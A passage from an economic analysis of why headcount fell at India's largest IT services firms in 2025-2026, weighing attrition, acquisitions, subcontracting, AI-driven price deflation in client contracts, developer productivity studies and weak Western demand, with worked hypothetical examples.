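The estimates use HCLTech's own attrition rate of 12.7 per cent, Infosys's rate of 13 per cent for the year to June 2026, and an assumed 13 per cent at Wipro and Tech Mahindra. At each of these firms, the fall is smaller than the estimated number of resignations, so it could have happened without dismissals, though this does not rule them out. The fall of 19,755 at TCS was also slightly smaller than its estimated resignations, and the other departures became apparent only from the separate figure for hiring.

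ANI reported that HCLTech's fall in headcount was its sharpest in at least five quarters. Constant-currency revenue had fallen 0.5 per cent from the previous quarter, but the company still expected full-year growth. Hiring about 2,800 experienced people, on top of its small graduate intake that quarter, would have been enough to reach the reported headcount. The next campus intake reversed the fall, so a reader who saw only the April to June figure might have mistaken a gap between intakes for the start of a long decline.

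Infosys's headcount fell right after growing by 5,043 to 337,034 between October and December 2025, according to DQ India.

At Tech Mahindra the decline was slower but lasted longer, continuing until June 2026.

Wipro had the largest fall in headcount relative to its estimated resignations in Q2 FY27. Resignations alone could explain the fall only if Wipro had almost stopped hiring, which is plausible because it had hired only 1,000 freshers since April. Dismissals or the sale of a business would also reduce headcount, and the quarterly total does not separate these causes.

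### Staff gained through acquisitions

People Matters reported that acquisitions accounted for most of the large firms' gains between April and December 2025. The five largest firms together gained only 17 employees in those nine months, compared with 17,764 in the same period a year earlier. Because the total was so close to zero, even one small acquisition could hide a decline in the firms' existing businesses.

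Wipro's gain of 6,529 employees between October and December 2025 is the clearest sign of an acquisition in the figures. At 13 per cent attrition, about 7,800 people would have resigned from Wipro that quarter. To replace them and still grow by that much, the company would have had to hire more than 14,000 people. Its campus intake for the whole of FY26 was about 7,500. Unless Wipro recruited experienced workers unusually fast, many of the new employees must have come from a business it bought.

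Acquisitions affect how much Wipro's workforce appears to have shrunk. Its headcount in September 2026 was 836 higher than a year earlier. If more than 836 of its current employees came through acquisitions during that year, the rest of the company shrank. The later fall of 6,716 was close to the earlier gain of 6,529, but the people who left were not necessarily the ones who had joined.

TCS has also bought businesses, though small ones for a company of its size. Its acquisitions of two US firms, ListEngage and Coastal Cloud, added more than 500 specialists in Salesforce software, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its employees.

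### Subcontractors and contract staff

Work can also continue after headcount falls if people outside the payroll take it over. The hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees and $36 million in revenue could dismiss 50 people and bring in 50 subcontractors to bill the same hours at the same rate. Its headcount would fall by 5 per cent while its revenue stayed the same, so revenue per employee would rise from $36,000 to about $37,900. That might look like a gain from AI even though nobody was working any faster. The change would show up in the firm's costs, which would now include the subcontractors' fees.

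In April 2026, Seksaria told analysts that higher spending on external consultants had reduced TCS's operating margin by 0.4 percentage points in the January to March quarter. On revenue of Rs 70,698 crore, that is about Rs 280 crore, or $30 million. If each consultant cost $100,000 a year, the extra money would pay for about 1,200 people that quarter. At Rs 2 million a year in India, it would pay for more than 5,600. Either number is significant compared with the net 2,356 employees TCS added in the same quarter.

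Seksaria said the company needed outside staff to meet demand and deliver projects on time while it built up its own capabilities. The larger bench the company reported in October 2026 is consistent with a shortage of particular skills, which TCS also gave as the reason for its dismissals a year earlier.

A less favourable explanation is that TCS may have cut more people than its projects could spare, as the increase in spending on subcontractors came just after it had lost more than 30,000 employees in six months. It may also prefer workers whom it can drop at the end of a contract without paying severance. The cost figures fit all of these explanations, and choosing between them would require knowing whether the subcontractors do the same kind of work as the people who left.

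Business Standard gave US visa policy as one reason for the industry's rising subcontracting costs. The policy probably affected TCS less than other firms. Kunnumal said in October 2025 that only about 500 TCS employees had travelled to the United States that financial year on H-1B visas, the main US permit for skilled foreign workers. HCLTech and Infosys, however, both expected their subcontracting costs to remain stable.

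Contract work is growing faster than permanent employment in India's technology sector. IT contract staffing grew by 10.1 per cent in FY26, while permanent jobs grew by 2.3 per cent, according to a report by the staffing company CIEL HR cited in IANS's *Contract staffing in India's tech sector grows four times faster* (2026). These contract staff are usually on a staffing company's payroll while they work for its client.

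Aditya Narayan Mishra, CIEL HR's chief executive, said companies were hiring experienced people for particular projects and to fill skill gaps, and that permanent teams would remain central. CIEL HR sells contract staffing, so it has an interest in describing this shift in hiring as lasting.

It is also hard to tell from the growth rates how many jobs were added. Contract staffing would have added more jobs than permanent employment only if there were already at least 23 contract workers for every 100 permanent ones. The number of permanent jobs across the sector grew by 2.3 per cent in a year when headcount at the five largest firms fell by about 0.5 per cent, so other employers must have been adding permanent staff.

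## How AI reduces the labour a client contract needs

The number of staff a contract needs depends on how much work the client sends and how long each piece takes:

labour needed = volume of work × hours per unit

Suppose an American insurer pays an Indian IT firm to maintain its claims-processing software. The insurer sends 12,000 tickets a year to report faults or request small changes, and the firm's team spends an average of 15 hours on each. The contract needs 180,000 hours of work a year, or 100 full-time employees working 1,800 hours each.

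AI tools reduce this labour mainly by shortening the time each ticket takes. They can also reduce the number of tickets by catching faults before users notice them.

### What the tools do and what people still check

The hours in this table are invented, but the tasks are typical of maintenance work.

| Step in handling a ticket | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the ticket and sending it to the right person | 1.0 | 0.5 |
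| Finding the cause | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Writing the change | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing and running tests | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Review, approval and release | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Total | 15.0 | 12.5 |

The simplest requests may need almost no human work. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, can reset passwords, route tickets, search for known fixes and do basic troubleshooting. For more serious faults, agents can prepare the case for an engineer. At its *Investor AI Day 2026* (2026), Infosys described agents that read the logs of Microsoft's cloud systems, predict faults and send each one to a support engineer with the relevant information.

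Engineers then use coding tools such as Claude Code or Codex to write the fix. Infosys chief executive Salil Parekh said in the company's *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that more than 80,000 employees work with such tools. That is about a quarter of Infosys' staff.

People still have to check the results. Infosys used AI to generate more than 2 million lines of code for Danske Bank, and the company's engineers had to validate them. On a project for the car rental company Hertz, one AI model wrote the code and a second model, from a different developer, checked it for mistakes. A model cannot reliably process millions of lines at once, so engineers working on old systems first condense the code and map how its parts connect. Many clients also insist on human approval. In a survey that TCS published in November 2026, only 10 per cent of respondents let AI act without human oversight.

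In the insurer's contract, the first four steps take a third less time, but review takes one and a half times as long because people are checking code they did not write, so total time falls by only a sixth.

A fall in the number of tickets would reduce labour further. TCS told analysts in July 2026 that it was using 70 AI agents to monitor and run IT systems for a large retailer, which now had 80 per cent fewer incidents. TCS did not say how many people the work had needed before or after. If the insurer's tickets fell by a tenth, the team would need 75 people, compared with the 83 it would need if only the handling time fell.

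### Why a 20 per cent gain cuts labour by 16.7 per cent

At 12.5 hours per ticket, the team produces 20 per cent more per hour. The same 12,000 tickets now take 150,000 hours, the work of about 83 people. That is 16.7 per cent fewer hours, because the new total is 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83.3 per cent, of the old one. The insurer would have to send 14,400 tickets, 20 per cent more, to keep all 100 people busy.

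The gap between the two percentages widens as the gains get larger. In Dhruvaraj's example, three engineers do work that used to need five. The labour needed falls by 40 per cent, but the client would have to order 67 per cent more work to keep all five employed.

Productivity claims are hard to interpret when they don't specify whether output per hour rises or the hours needed fall. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, told analysts in July 2026 that some rivals were promising gains of 70 to 80 per cent over five to seven years. If output per hour rises by 75 per cent, the same work needs 43 per cent fewer people, whereas if the hours fall by 75 per cent, it needs 75 per cent fewer.

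### How the client claims part of the saving

Assume the insurer pays a fixed $4.5 million a year, and that each hour of work costs the supplier $20 in pay and overheads. Before AI, the supplier spends $3.6 million and makes a profit of $900,000, a margin of 20 per cent. With AI, its costs fall to $3 million, so there is $600,000 a year for the two sides to divide. (The AI tools also cost money. At $100 a month for each of the 83 people, they would use up about a sixth of the saving.)

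The insurer's best chance to claim a share of any saving is at contract renewal. Infosys's chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said on the July call that clients had always asked for productivity improvements at renewal and that AI had brought a further reduction. Parekh added that clients sometimes ask mid-contract, after AI companies make progress or when clients believe a saving is now possible.

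Biswajit Maity, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Dhruvaraj that such early renegotiations were becoming more common but were not yet widespread. Most involve large companies that can measure what AI has saved. Some clients ask for a price cut of 25 to 30 per cent, while others want more work for the same money or a share of the gains.

The table shows the supplier's position after several possible agreements. The last column matters because the supplier saves nothing when a contract needs 17 fewer people if it is still paying those people to wait for other work.

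| Agreement at renewal | Annual price | Profit if the 17 people leave or move to other paid work | Profit if they stay on the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier keeps the whole saving | $4.50m | $1.50m (33%) | $0.90m (20%) |
| Client takes half | $4.20m | $1.20m (29%) | $0.60m (14%) |
| Client takes all of it | $3.90m | $0.90m (23%) | $0.30m (8%) |
| Client gets a 25% price cut | $3.38m | $0.38m (11%) | loss of $0.23m |

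If the client takes the whole saving, the supplier's revenue falls by 13 per cent but its profit in dollars does not change. Revenue per employee rises slightly, from $45,000 to $46,800, because labour falls by a larger percentage than the price. A firm with many such contracts could report higher margins and higher revenue per employee while its business shrank.

A 20 per cent gain in output per hour is too small to preserve a supplier's 20 per cent margin after a 25 per cent price cut. The supplier would need to raise output per hour by a third.

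### What happens to the team

The supplier may not need to dismiss anyone. At an attrition rate of 13 per cent, 13 of the 100 people would resign within a year. The supplier could leave those places empty and find other projects for the four other people the contract no longer needs.

Staff are harder to move to other projects when many contracts need fewer people at once. Kashish records that HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, said during FY26 that productivity improvements had freed up a good number of staff and that the company could not readily redeploy all of them. Automation was also taking over some of the entry-level tasks they might have moved to. Infosys says it has retrained its staff and has not restructured its workforce.

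### How the type of contract changes the incentive

Under a time-and-materials contract, a supplier can reduce its own profit by becoming more efficient. If the insurer paid $25 an hour, the reduction in hours would cut its bill from $4.5 million to $3.75 million. The supplier's costs would fall by only $600,000, so its profit would drop from $900,000 to $750,000. It would have a reason to adopt AI slowly, unless it had other paid work for the people it freed or feared that a rival would offer a smaller team.

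Vijayakumar said HCLTech tells clients that its AI platform, AI Force, can reduce the work they need, even though the company loses revenue as a result.

Under a fixed-price contract, a supplier earns more if it uses AI early. In a three-year contract at $4.5 million a year, a supplier that made the saving from the first day would earn an extra $1.8 million before renewal. The supplier also has a reason to keep quiet about the gain, because the client will use any evidence of it to negotiate a lower price.

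An outcome-based contract, such as one that pays for keeping the claims system available, goes further because the supplier benefits both from needing fewer hours and from preventing tickets. Maity groups contracts priced per ticket with hourly ones as the most exposed to AI, because a supplier that prevents faults has fewer tickets to bill.

Several recent deals show how firms divide the gains and the risk. The Reuters reporters Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh (2026), in *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts as clients demand more*, describe two of them, citing people familiar with the terms:

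- Cognizant, a US-based rival of the six firms, agreed in February 2026 to split AI-related savings with Daimler Truck.
- HCLTech agreed in June 2025 to manage cloud systems for the German utility E.ON without any payment in the first year. Payments from the second year depend on efficiency gains and business results.

The E.ON contract requires HCLTech to pay its staff for a year before it earns anything, and to bear the loss if the gains fall short. Joshi called some competitors' promises "irrational" and said Tech Mahindra had chosen not to take such risks. Vijayakumar said HCLTech walked away from deals that would have added at least $1 billion to its order book.

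Outcome-based pricing seems to have spread furthest in back-office work, where results such as paid invoices are easy to count. TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, told Reuters that about 80 per cent of the company's contracts in finance, human resources and other business services now used outcome measures. A person with knowledge of the matter said this was double the share in late 2023. The figure does not cover TCS's much larger software business. Malik (2026), in *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI*, reports a similar shift across the industry.

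Joshi has suggested pricing work in "service tokens", each covering a defined piece of a process such as accounts payable. The client would pay per piece, whether a person or an AI system did it, and the price would change as AI took on more of the work.

### What the firms say about AI deflation

The large firms agree that AI is lowering the price of existing work, but some disclose much more detail than others. TCS gave the clearest figure for individual contracts. Krithivasan said in July 2026 that in most places TCS passed on a productivity gain of around 10 to 15 per cent to clients, and that clients often gave it more work in return.

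In the *HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Vijayakumar said AI could disrupt 40 per cent of the industry, including application support, traditional infrastructure operations and customer support. He expected this part to shrink by 3 to 5 per cent a year for a few years. For HCLTech's own mix of services, he put the effect at 2 to 3 per cent. On its FY26 revenue of $14.7 billion, that is roughly $290 million to $440 million a year.

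The TCS and HCLTech figures are consistent with each other if most clients wait until renewal for a price cut. Infosys says its large deals usually last three to five years. A price cut of 10 to 15 per cent every five years averages 2 to 3 per cent a year, and the same cut every three years averages about 3 to 5 per cent.

The demands Reuters reported are much larger. Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian IT firm, said clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30 per cent less. If all clients won such cuts every three to five years, prices would fall by 5 to 10 per cent a year. Clients may get much smaller cuts than they demand, though Vijayakumar has also said that a deal once worth $100 million might now bring in about $80 million. HCLTech would need to win a quarter more work at the new prices to book the same amount.

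Infosys acknowledges that prices on existing work are falling but does not publish a figure. Sanghrajka said the company's overall pricing was still rising, though by less than it had expected. Infosys charges more for AI skills and consulting, which can raise its average price even as renewals get cheaper.

The largest firms have the most to lose because they hold most of the old contracts. The brokerage Kotak Institutional Equities reached the same conclusion, according to ANI's *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026). A smaller rival can offer a low AI-based price for work it does not yet have without reducing its revenue. In April to June 2026, revenue rose 16 per cent at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, while revenue at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech rose by 1 to 3 per cent.

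So far the price cuts have not visibly damaged profits. In July to September 2026, TCS kept its operating margin at 24 per cent and Infosys kept its at 21 per cent (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*). The firms may be keeping part of the saving from AI, but the weaker rupee also helped. It added 0.7 percentage points to Infosys's margin in the previous quarter.

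### What studies of programmers have measured

Company examples usually describe successful projects and don't compare them with similar work done without AI. Infosys says that its developers worked twice as fast on one Microsoft project, but the time to market improved by only 35 per cent. A project includes more than writing code. If coding takes 40 per cent of the hours, doubling its speed saves 20 per cent of the total.

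Controlled experiments have found smaller effects. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers given access to GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, completed about 26 per cent more tasks. If the tasks were the same size and quality, each would need about 21 per cent less labour.

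Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that AI slowed programmers down. They asked 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether each task allowed AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The result is relevant to maintenance teams, who also work on large, old systems, but these teams often know the code less well and may gain more from a tool that explains it.

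METR, the research organisation that ran that study, published follow-up results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first study now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, while new recruits took about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. They also probably understate the time saved, because some programmers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI.

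An 18 per cent saving in time means 22 per cent more output per hour, close to the gain in the insurer's contract. The 10 to 15 per cent that TCS passes on is also closer to these results than to a doubling of speed. However, the experiments tested older tools than suppliers had by late 2026, and newer agents can complete much longer tasks, so current gains may be larger.

If the 80,000 Infosys employees who use coding tools each produced 20 per cent more, their current work would need about 13,000 fewer people.

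### Clients that do the work themselves

A client can also use AI to do the work itself instead of buying the service. Executives told Reuters that they were losing some work entirely as customers used AI to move tasks in-house. The work still gets done, often with fewer people, but none of it goes to the supplier. If the insurer handled 3,000 tickets of average difficulty itself, the supplier would need about 63 people instead of 83.

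Reuters did not report how much work the firms had lost this way. That loss is also hard to separate from work that clients move to their own GCCs for other reasons.

Infosys's chairman, Nandan Nilekani, argued at the investor day that easier programming would help suppliers because companies would hire firms like Infosys to build software they used to buy. Some probably will, but AI tools also make it easier for a client's own staff to build that software.

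AI developers and cloud companies have also begun to offer services of this kind. In July, Parekh said that a few hundred or a couple of thousand specialists could not match Infosys's 300,000 employees, and that he expected to work with these companies as partners. The size of Infosys's workforce is less of an advantage if each project needs fewer people.

### Whether new work replaces the lost hours

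Cheaper software may lead clients to order more of it. The break-even point for the insurer's contract is 20 per cent more tickets, however the two sides divide the saving. If the insurer takes the whole saving, the price per ticket falls by 13 per cent, from $375 to $325. If it takes half, the price falls by only 7 per cent, which gives it less reason to order the extra work.

Modernising old systems is the most obvious source of new demand. Nilekani said that many large companies spent 60 to 80 per cent of their IT budgets on maintaining existing systems, some of which only a few people in their seventies still understood. Replacing them used to be too slow and expensive, but AI has made it affordable. Infosys is rebuilding about 3 million lines of code for Hertz's reservations, fleet management and pricing.

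These projects create work that clients had put off for years, but they are temporary, and a successful one should leave less maintenance afterwards. Nilekani himself said clients wanted to cut maintenance to 30 or 40 per cent of their spending. Some of the savings would pay for new systems, but every Hertz-style project would also remove some of the routine work that supports large teams.

Forecasts for new work are high. Infosys cited an estimate at its investor day that AI services would be worth $300 billion to $400 billion a year by 2030. HCLTech expects 55 per cent of the market, including data, cloud and cybersecurity, to grow by about 10 per cent a year with AI's help, and another 5 per cent, consisting of new AI services, to grow by 30 per cent. These figures imply overall growth of 5 to 6 per cent once the shrinking 40 per cent is included. HCLTech forecast growth of only 1 to 4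 per cent for itself in FY27, partly because two large clients were cutting their budgets.

Actual AI revenue is growing quickly. The shares below for TCS and HCLTech are calculated from their total revenue.

| Company | Period | AI revenue | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys | October to December 2025 | – | 5.5% |
| Infosys | April to June 2026 | about $417m | 8.2% |
| Infosys | July to September 2026 | – | 10.5% |
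| TCS | April to June 2026 | $2.6bn a year | about 8.5% |
| TCS | July to September 2026 | $3.1bn a year | about 10% |
| HCLTech | January to March 2026 | $155m | about 4% |

The latest Infosys figure comes from *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026), and the latest TCS figure comes from *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026). EconoTimes warns that the companies define their measures differently, so the table is a poor way to rank them. Infosys, for example, excludes traditional services to which it has added AI.

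At Infosys and TCS, a fall in other revenue offset half or more of the latest growth in AI revenue. Infosys's AI revenue rose by 29 per cent between the June and September quarters, but its total revenue rose by only 1.2 per cent in constant currency, so its other revenue must have fallen by about 1.3 per cent. At TCS, AI revenue rose by roughly $125 million and total revenue by about $40 million, so other revenue fell by around $85 million, or 1.2 per cent.

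AI deflation probably explains only part of that decline. Clients also cancelled projects and cut budgets, and a firm can reclassify an old project as AI work when it adds new tools to it. Still, the figures fit the bank BNP Paribas's conclusion that AI work is growing while existing business shrinks as clients claim the productivity gains for themselves, reported in IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). The brokerage Systematix expects pressure on prices to increase before new demand makes up for it, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026).

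Parekh told analysts in July that the same work might need fewer people, "but there is more work". His company's results for the quarter do little to support the claim that there is more work. Revenue grew by 1 per cent from the previous quarter, but acquisitions contributed about 1.1 percentage points, so the existing business did not grow. A client cancelled one programme, which reduced growth by half a percentage point. Headcount fell by about 500 even though more than 2,000 people joined through acquisitions.

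New revenue must also last to support permanent jobs. A maintenance contract brings in money for years, but Krithivasan said many of TCS's AI projects took only one or two quarters, after which the company had to win new ones.

AI work may also need fewer people for each dollar it earns. TCS's chief financial officer, Samir Seksaria, said in FY26 that revenue per person on AI and data work was much higher than the company average. If it were 50 per cent above that average, $85 million of new AI work would need only two-thirds as many people as the $85 million of average work it replaced.

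## Cost-cutting, weak demand and work moved to clients' own centres

The large Indian IT firms would probably be hiring slowly even if AI had not lowered the price of their work. Their revenue is growing slowly, salaries rise most years, and some clients now do more of the work in their own Indian offices.

### Slow growth and pressure on margins

The table shows how the five largest firms performed in July to September 2026. The growth and margin figures come from Dhruvaraj. Growth is measured in constant currency against the same quarter of 2025. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after staff and other running costs.

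| Company | Revenue growth | Operating margin | Margin change from previous quarter (percentage points) | Headcount change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 2.8% | 24.0% | none | +0.8% |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21.0% | none | +0.2% |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% | +1.3 | +1.6% |
| Wipro (IT services) | 0.6% | 16.5% | +0.5 | +0.4% |
| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% | +0.4 | −2.6% |

Tech Mahindra's sales grew the fastest of the five firms, but it was the only one whose workforce shrank, so weak sales cannot explain its loss of about 4,000 people. It also has the lowest profit margin of the five. According to Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* (2026), Tech Mahindra's new management is restructuring the business to raise that margin.

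Pay is these firms' largest cost. The rating agency ICRA tracked the same five companies in *Hiring unlikely to pick up materially over the near time* (2024). Their average cost per employee rose by 25 per cent between FY22 and FY24, from Rs 1.89 million to Rs 2.37 million, while revenue per employee stayed at around $50,000. Employee costs rose from 54.5 to 58 per cent of revenue, and the operating margin fell from 24.8 to 22 per cent. ICRA concluded that the firms had hired less to control costs.

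A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a firm's revenue grows by 2 per cent and it raises pay by 5 per cent. To keep employee costs at 58 per cent of revenue, it has to reduce its headcount by about 3 per cent:

1.02 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.97

A weaker rupee can reverse that result. If each dollar from clients buys 6 per cent more rupees and the firm pays all its staff in rupees, its rupee revenue grows by about 8 per cent. It could then add 3 per cent more people at the same margin. In practice the benefit is smaller because staff in the United States and Europe earn dollars, pounds or euros.

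Pay rises still affect the results. Before TCS reported on April to June 2026, Khandelwal (2026) wrote that analysts expected its operating profit to fall by 2 per cent from the previous quarter because of annual pay rises, even though they expected revenue to rise by 1.3 per cent.

### How firms save on staff

A firm that needs to protect its margin can start by reducing its bench, the employees not billed to clients. If the five largest firms billed 84 per cent of their employees and raised that to 85 per cent, they could do the same work with about 18,000 fewer people. Across all six firms, an increase of less than 1.5 percentage points would be enough to remove 24,422 jobs.

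Firms can shrink the bench by waiting to hire until a client has signed a contract. In *Index Insider*, a weekly briefing from the research and advisory firm ISG, Jones and Sarangan (2025) found that IT companies worldwide were hiring mainly to replace people who left, and no longer ahead of demand. Mohit Joshi said Tech Mahindra's campus recruitment was uneven because the company had limited visibility of future revenue. He expected the programme to resume as visibility improved.

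Higher utilisation can reduce hiring for only so long, and TCS has already gone the other way and enlarged its bench.

Removing layers of management saves more per person. In the staffing pyramid described earlier, a senior employee costs $35,000 a year and a junior $4,000. A firm that removed ten seniors and hired 20 juniors would save $270,000 a year while its headcount rose by ten. A company can therefore cut costs this way while reporting a growing workforce. ICRA's *Rebooting the Code* (2025) lists changes to the pyramid and higher utilisation among the ways it expected firms to hold their margins at 22 to 23 per cent in FY26. TCS's dismissals of middle and senior staff had this effect, whatever their main purpose.

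A higher margin is weak evidence that a firm has cut jobs. Wipro's latest quarter looks like a case of cost-cutting, because its margin rose by half a percentage point as its headcount fell by 6,716. But HCLTech's margin rose by more than twice as much in the quarter when it added 6,450 people. Most of its recruits were freshers, who have low salaries and may have joined late in the quarter, and the company also credited its own use of AI for the higher margin.

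### Crisil's outlook

Crisil Ratings, another Indian rating agency, expects little hiring in FY27 or FY28. In July 2026 it forecast revenue growth of 1 to 3 per cent in FY27 and 2 to 4 per cent in FY28, according to ANI's *Indian IT Growth Stays Muted at 1-3% Amid AI Disruption* (2026). It expects mid-sized companies to grow faster, at high single-digit rates.

Crisil's forecast covers 26 companies that earn 55 per cent of the industry's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IT Services Revenue Growth and Net Headcount Addition To Remain Muted*. Crisil expects them to keep operating margins of 22 to 23 per cent in FY27 by raising utilisation, automating work and hiring selectively for AI skills. A 5 to 7 per cent fall in the rupee should also help, but Crisil thinks this benefit will probably fade the following year. If it does, the firms will have to fund pay rises another way, and cutting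 headcount is an obvious option.

Prokerala's *Indian IT sector's revenue growth to remain stable at 6 pc* (2026) reports a more optimistic forecast from Brickwork Ratings, a smaller agency, of 6 per cent growth for FY27. The forecast covers the wider sector and may include more of the gain from the weaker rupee. Brickwork also reports that annual pay rises and spending on AI specialists reduced margins at the start of the year.

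Aditya Jhaver, a director at Crisil, said in Deccan Chronicle's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* that these companies used to expand their workforces by 6 to 8 per cent a year. They added about 96,000 people in FY23 and almost none over the past two years. He attributes the slowdown to AI, economic uncertainty and tighter client budgets, and does not expect hiring to recover fully even if revenue does.

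### Whether AI spending displaces hiring

Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, argued in a post on X in August 2026 that AI was reducing hiring because funds once meant for new employees were going to AI and data centres. He attributed this partly to steep rises in the prices of servers and memory. Kanchwala reports in *The Money That Would Have Gone To New Employees* that Vembu said this was also true of Zoho, which had avoided layoffs but was hiring more slowly than before.

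The argument fits Zoho better than the six firms. Zoho sells software that it runs for its customers, so it needs its own servers. An IT services firm mostly works on systems for which the client pays the computing costs.

Wipro's gross margin in IT services, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, fell by 0.92 percentage points in FY26. Entrepreneur India quotes the company as attributing the fall mainly to a Rs 2,355 crore rise in employee compensation, which came from pay rises, promotions and a larger workforce, including people from acquisitions. Wipro did not name servers or AI tools as the main cause.

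TCS is a better example for Vembu because it has started building data centres through HyperVault, a business it owns jointly with the private equity firm TPG. Tata announced that the two partners would invest up to Rs 18,000 crore over several years, with TPG providing up to Rs 8,820 crore. That leaves at most Rs 9,180 crore for TCS, or about three weeks of its employee costs. Spread over five years, the money would pay for around 7,000 people, just over 1 per cent of its workforce.

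TCS had spent far less than that by the time its headcount fell most sharply. At the end of December 2025, HyperVault had a net worth of Rs 208 crore and no revenue, according to PSU Connect. A later plan would cost up to Rs 70,000 crore, but INDmoney's *TCS's ₹70,000 Crore AI Data Centre Bet* points out that HyperVault would share the cost with partners and build in phases as customers required. TCS could also pay for data centres by returning less money to shareholders. It declared another dividend in October 2026, according to Prokerala.

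AI tools for employees may be a more direct cost. At an assumed $100 a month each, tools for the 80,000 Infosys employees who write code with AI would cost $96 million a year. That is less than half a per cent of Infosys's revenue, but about what 3,600 employees cost at TCS's average. Heavy use of AI agents could cost much more.

Vembu also observed that large companies were moving their IT budgets towards AI. This point applies directly to the six firms, because a client that spends more on AI models and computing may have less left for outside engineers.

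### The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022

During the pandemic, companies around the world rushed to put their services online, and Indian IT firms hired at a record rate. Xpheno counted more than 500,000 new IT jobs in India in FY22. IndBiz's *IT sector creates half a million jobs in FY22, surpasses earlier estimates* (2022), on an Indian government website, gives the same total, citing media reports. Large Indian firms accounted for more than 300,000 of the jobs, multinationals more than 160,000 and smaller suppliers more than 50,000. Earlier forecasts were for 220,000 to 260,000.

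| Year | Net addition at the five largest firms |
|---|---|
| FY21 | +86,631 |
| FY22 | about +243,000 (without Tech Mahindra) |
| FY23 | +85,555 |
| FY24 | −69,167 |
| FY25 | +12,718 |
| FY26 | −6,981 |
| H1 FY27 | +16,055 |

The numbers for FY21, FY23 and FY24 are sums of ICRA's quarterly data, and the FY25 number comes from Kumar. For FY22 the table uses IndBiz's figure because ICRA's looks too high. ICRA's four quarters add up to 348,772, which would mean that Tech Mahindra alone had hired more than 100,000 people, over two-thirds of its present workforce.

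Firms were hiring partly to replace people who left. Attrition reached about 23 per cent in early 2022, as employers offered higher pay to compete for the same engineers, and later settled at around 13 per cent. A firm that hired enough people to replace 23 per cent of its staff over the coming year, and then lost only 13 per cent, would have 10 per cent more employees than it had planned for. Across the five largest firms, that would be 160,000 extra people.

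Demand weakened at the same time. According to ICRA, annual growth in the five firms' dollar revenue fell from 20.4 per cent in April to June 2021 to 8.6 per cent in October to December 2022. A year later, revenue was shrinking slightly. The firms moved people from the bench to projects and stopped replacing many of those who left.

Their combined headcount began to fall in October to December 2022, the quarter in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started the decline. AI probably also had little to do with the loss of 69,000 jobs in FY24, when coding tools were much less capable than they are now. That loss was the largest annual fall in the table and nearly three times Xpheno's figure for 2026.

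The job losses reversed only part of the earlier hiring. Jones and Sarangan found that the global industry added an average of 107,000 people a quarter for six quarters, or about 642,000 in total, then lost an average of 17,000 a quarter for the next six, or about 102,000. The five Indian firms had roughly 1.6 million employees at their peak in September 2022, a figure calculated backwards from recent totals. Four years later they had about 56,000 fewer.

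The surplus from 2022 is unlikely to be a direct reason for low hiring in 2026, because four years of ordinary resignations should have removed it. It may still raise costs, because graduates who joined in 2022 and stayed now have four years' experience and expect to be paid for it.

### Weak demand from American and European clients

Clients in the United States and Europe provide nearly 85 per cent of the industry's revenue, according to Jhaver. When they are unsure about the economy, they usually first cut discretionary spending on projects they can postpone without disrupting their business, such as a redesigned app or a new data system. They keep paying for maintenance of essential systems, such as a bank's payment software.

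Suppose a client cancels a project that employs 50 people at a firm with 1,000 staff. The revenue stops, and the 50 move to the bench. At an attrition rate of 13 per cent, about 11 employees resign each month, so the firm could place all 50 in the vacancies within five months if they had the right skills. It would not dismiss anyone, but it would hire almost nobody during that time.

TCS reported in October 2026 that clients were still questioning discretionary projects with no quick benefit. The brokerage Nomura noted that the value of new contracts over the past twelve months was no higher than in the year before (Business Standard, *TCS Q2 review*, 2026). Infosys lowered its forecast for FY27 revenue growth from between 1.5 and 3 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent (Dhruvaraj, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*, 2026).

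The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026) reported that technology job openings in India also fell, by 14 per cent in a month, and linked the fall to uncertainty in the US market.

Kumar also cites the loss of 120,000 jobs in the US information sector in the year to September 2026 as a sign of weakness. This is a poor measure of demand for Indian IT services. The sector includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies, but not the banks and retailers that buy much of the firms' work. A client whose workforce shrinks may even outsource more as a result.

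In November 2025, Jones and Sarangan judged that slow growth was more likely than AI to be the cause of flat headcount. They were writing about the global industry, and AI tools have improved considerably since. Their explanation still fits the older data well, because hiring had already been stalled for more than two years when they wrote.

### US visa rules

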